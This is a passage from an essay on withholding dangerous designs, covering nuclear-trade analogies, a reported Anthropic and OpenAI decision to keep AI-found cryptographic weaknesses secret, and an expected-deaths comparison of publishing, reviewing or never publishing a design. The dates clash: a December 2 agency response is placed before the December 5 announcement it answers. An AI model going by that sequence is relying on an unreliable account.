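An owner who knows a design's recipients can refuse suspicious applicants and offer the rest updates and advice, which makes them less likely to break the terms. This restores some of the continuing relationship that suppliers and buyers had in civilian nuclear trade. Known recipients can still leak a design, as Khan did with Urenco's centrifuge designs.

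Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of discoveries that their AI systems had helped to make. On December 5, 2026, they announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, are keeping their methods secret, and did not name the affected algorithms.

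In July, Anthropic had made the opposite choice with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks in detail, one on a digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Together, the two decisions suggest that it is sensible to publish a weakness if nobody depends on what it affects, and otherwise to give defenders time first.

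Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most dangerous designs because it doesn't have to last. Newer encryption standards without these weaknesses already exist, and both companies plan to switch to them by mid-2027. Once everyone has switched, the secret will matter much less, although old intercepted messages could remain exposed. A design that turned common materials into a weapon might have no such remedy, so its owner would have to keep it secret indefinitely.

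That would be difficult if other people were working on the same problem. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that someone else finds and publishes a design, it has a 70 percent chance of staying secret for one year and about a 17 percent chance of staying secret for five. For example, two competing companies found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other. Their joint statement acknowledges that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

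The announcement itself may also help others, since it confirms that there is something to find. But saying nothing would have given people less reason to switch quickly to safer encryption. The decision is too recent to judge by its results.

### What withholding costs

Keeping the garage fusion generator secret prevents the bomb but also denies the world cheap, clean power. Governments have usually been unwilling to give up benefits on that scale. Research reactors that use highly enriched fuel are still running because people need the isotopes and the science. The National Academies found no other source that could supply similar neutrons for the same work.

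The harm from a delay depends on what the design would have done in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, publishing the plans for a workshop machine added 0.6 expected deaths over ten years. Suppose the machine would also prevent one fatal accident every five years, or two in ten years. The owner could publish the plans now, never publish them, or wait six months for a review that finds half of all harmful uses and publish only if it finds none.

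The review would halve the added risk to 0.3 expected deaths. But six months without the machine would lead to 0.1 expected deaths, and withholding the design whenever the review found a harmful use would lead to about another 0.1. The last column shows the same calculation for the version of the machine that also made a scarce material easy to produce.

| Choice | Expected deaths, original machine | Expected deaths, version that makes the scarce material |
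|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Review first, publish if it finds nothing | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Never publish | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For the original machine, a six-month review is only slightly better than publishing at once, and a review lasting a little over a year would be worse. For the more dangerous version, even a fairly good review leaves too much risk, so the owner should keep the plans private. This is a reason to review most designs quickly and spend more time on those that affect the hardest step toward a weapon.

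The calculation assumes that nobody else publishes the same design. If there were an even chance that someone else would publish it immediately, keeping the design private would prevent half as much harm and lose half as much benefit.

Withholding designs also makes access to them unequal. Many countries resent that a few states can enrich uranium while others have to buy their fuel, and a safety policy that reserved the best AI designs for rich countries or large companies could provoke similar resentment. People without access would have trouble checking whether the secrecy was justified.

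Because of the cryptography decision, owners of systems that use older encryption already have to decide how quickly to replace it without knowing whether theirs is one of the weak ones. On December 2, three US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that the companies didn't say in their later statement whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin signatures is affected.
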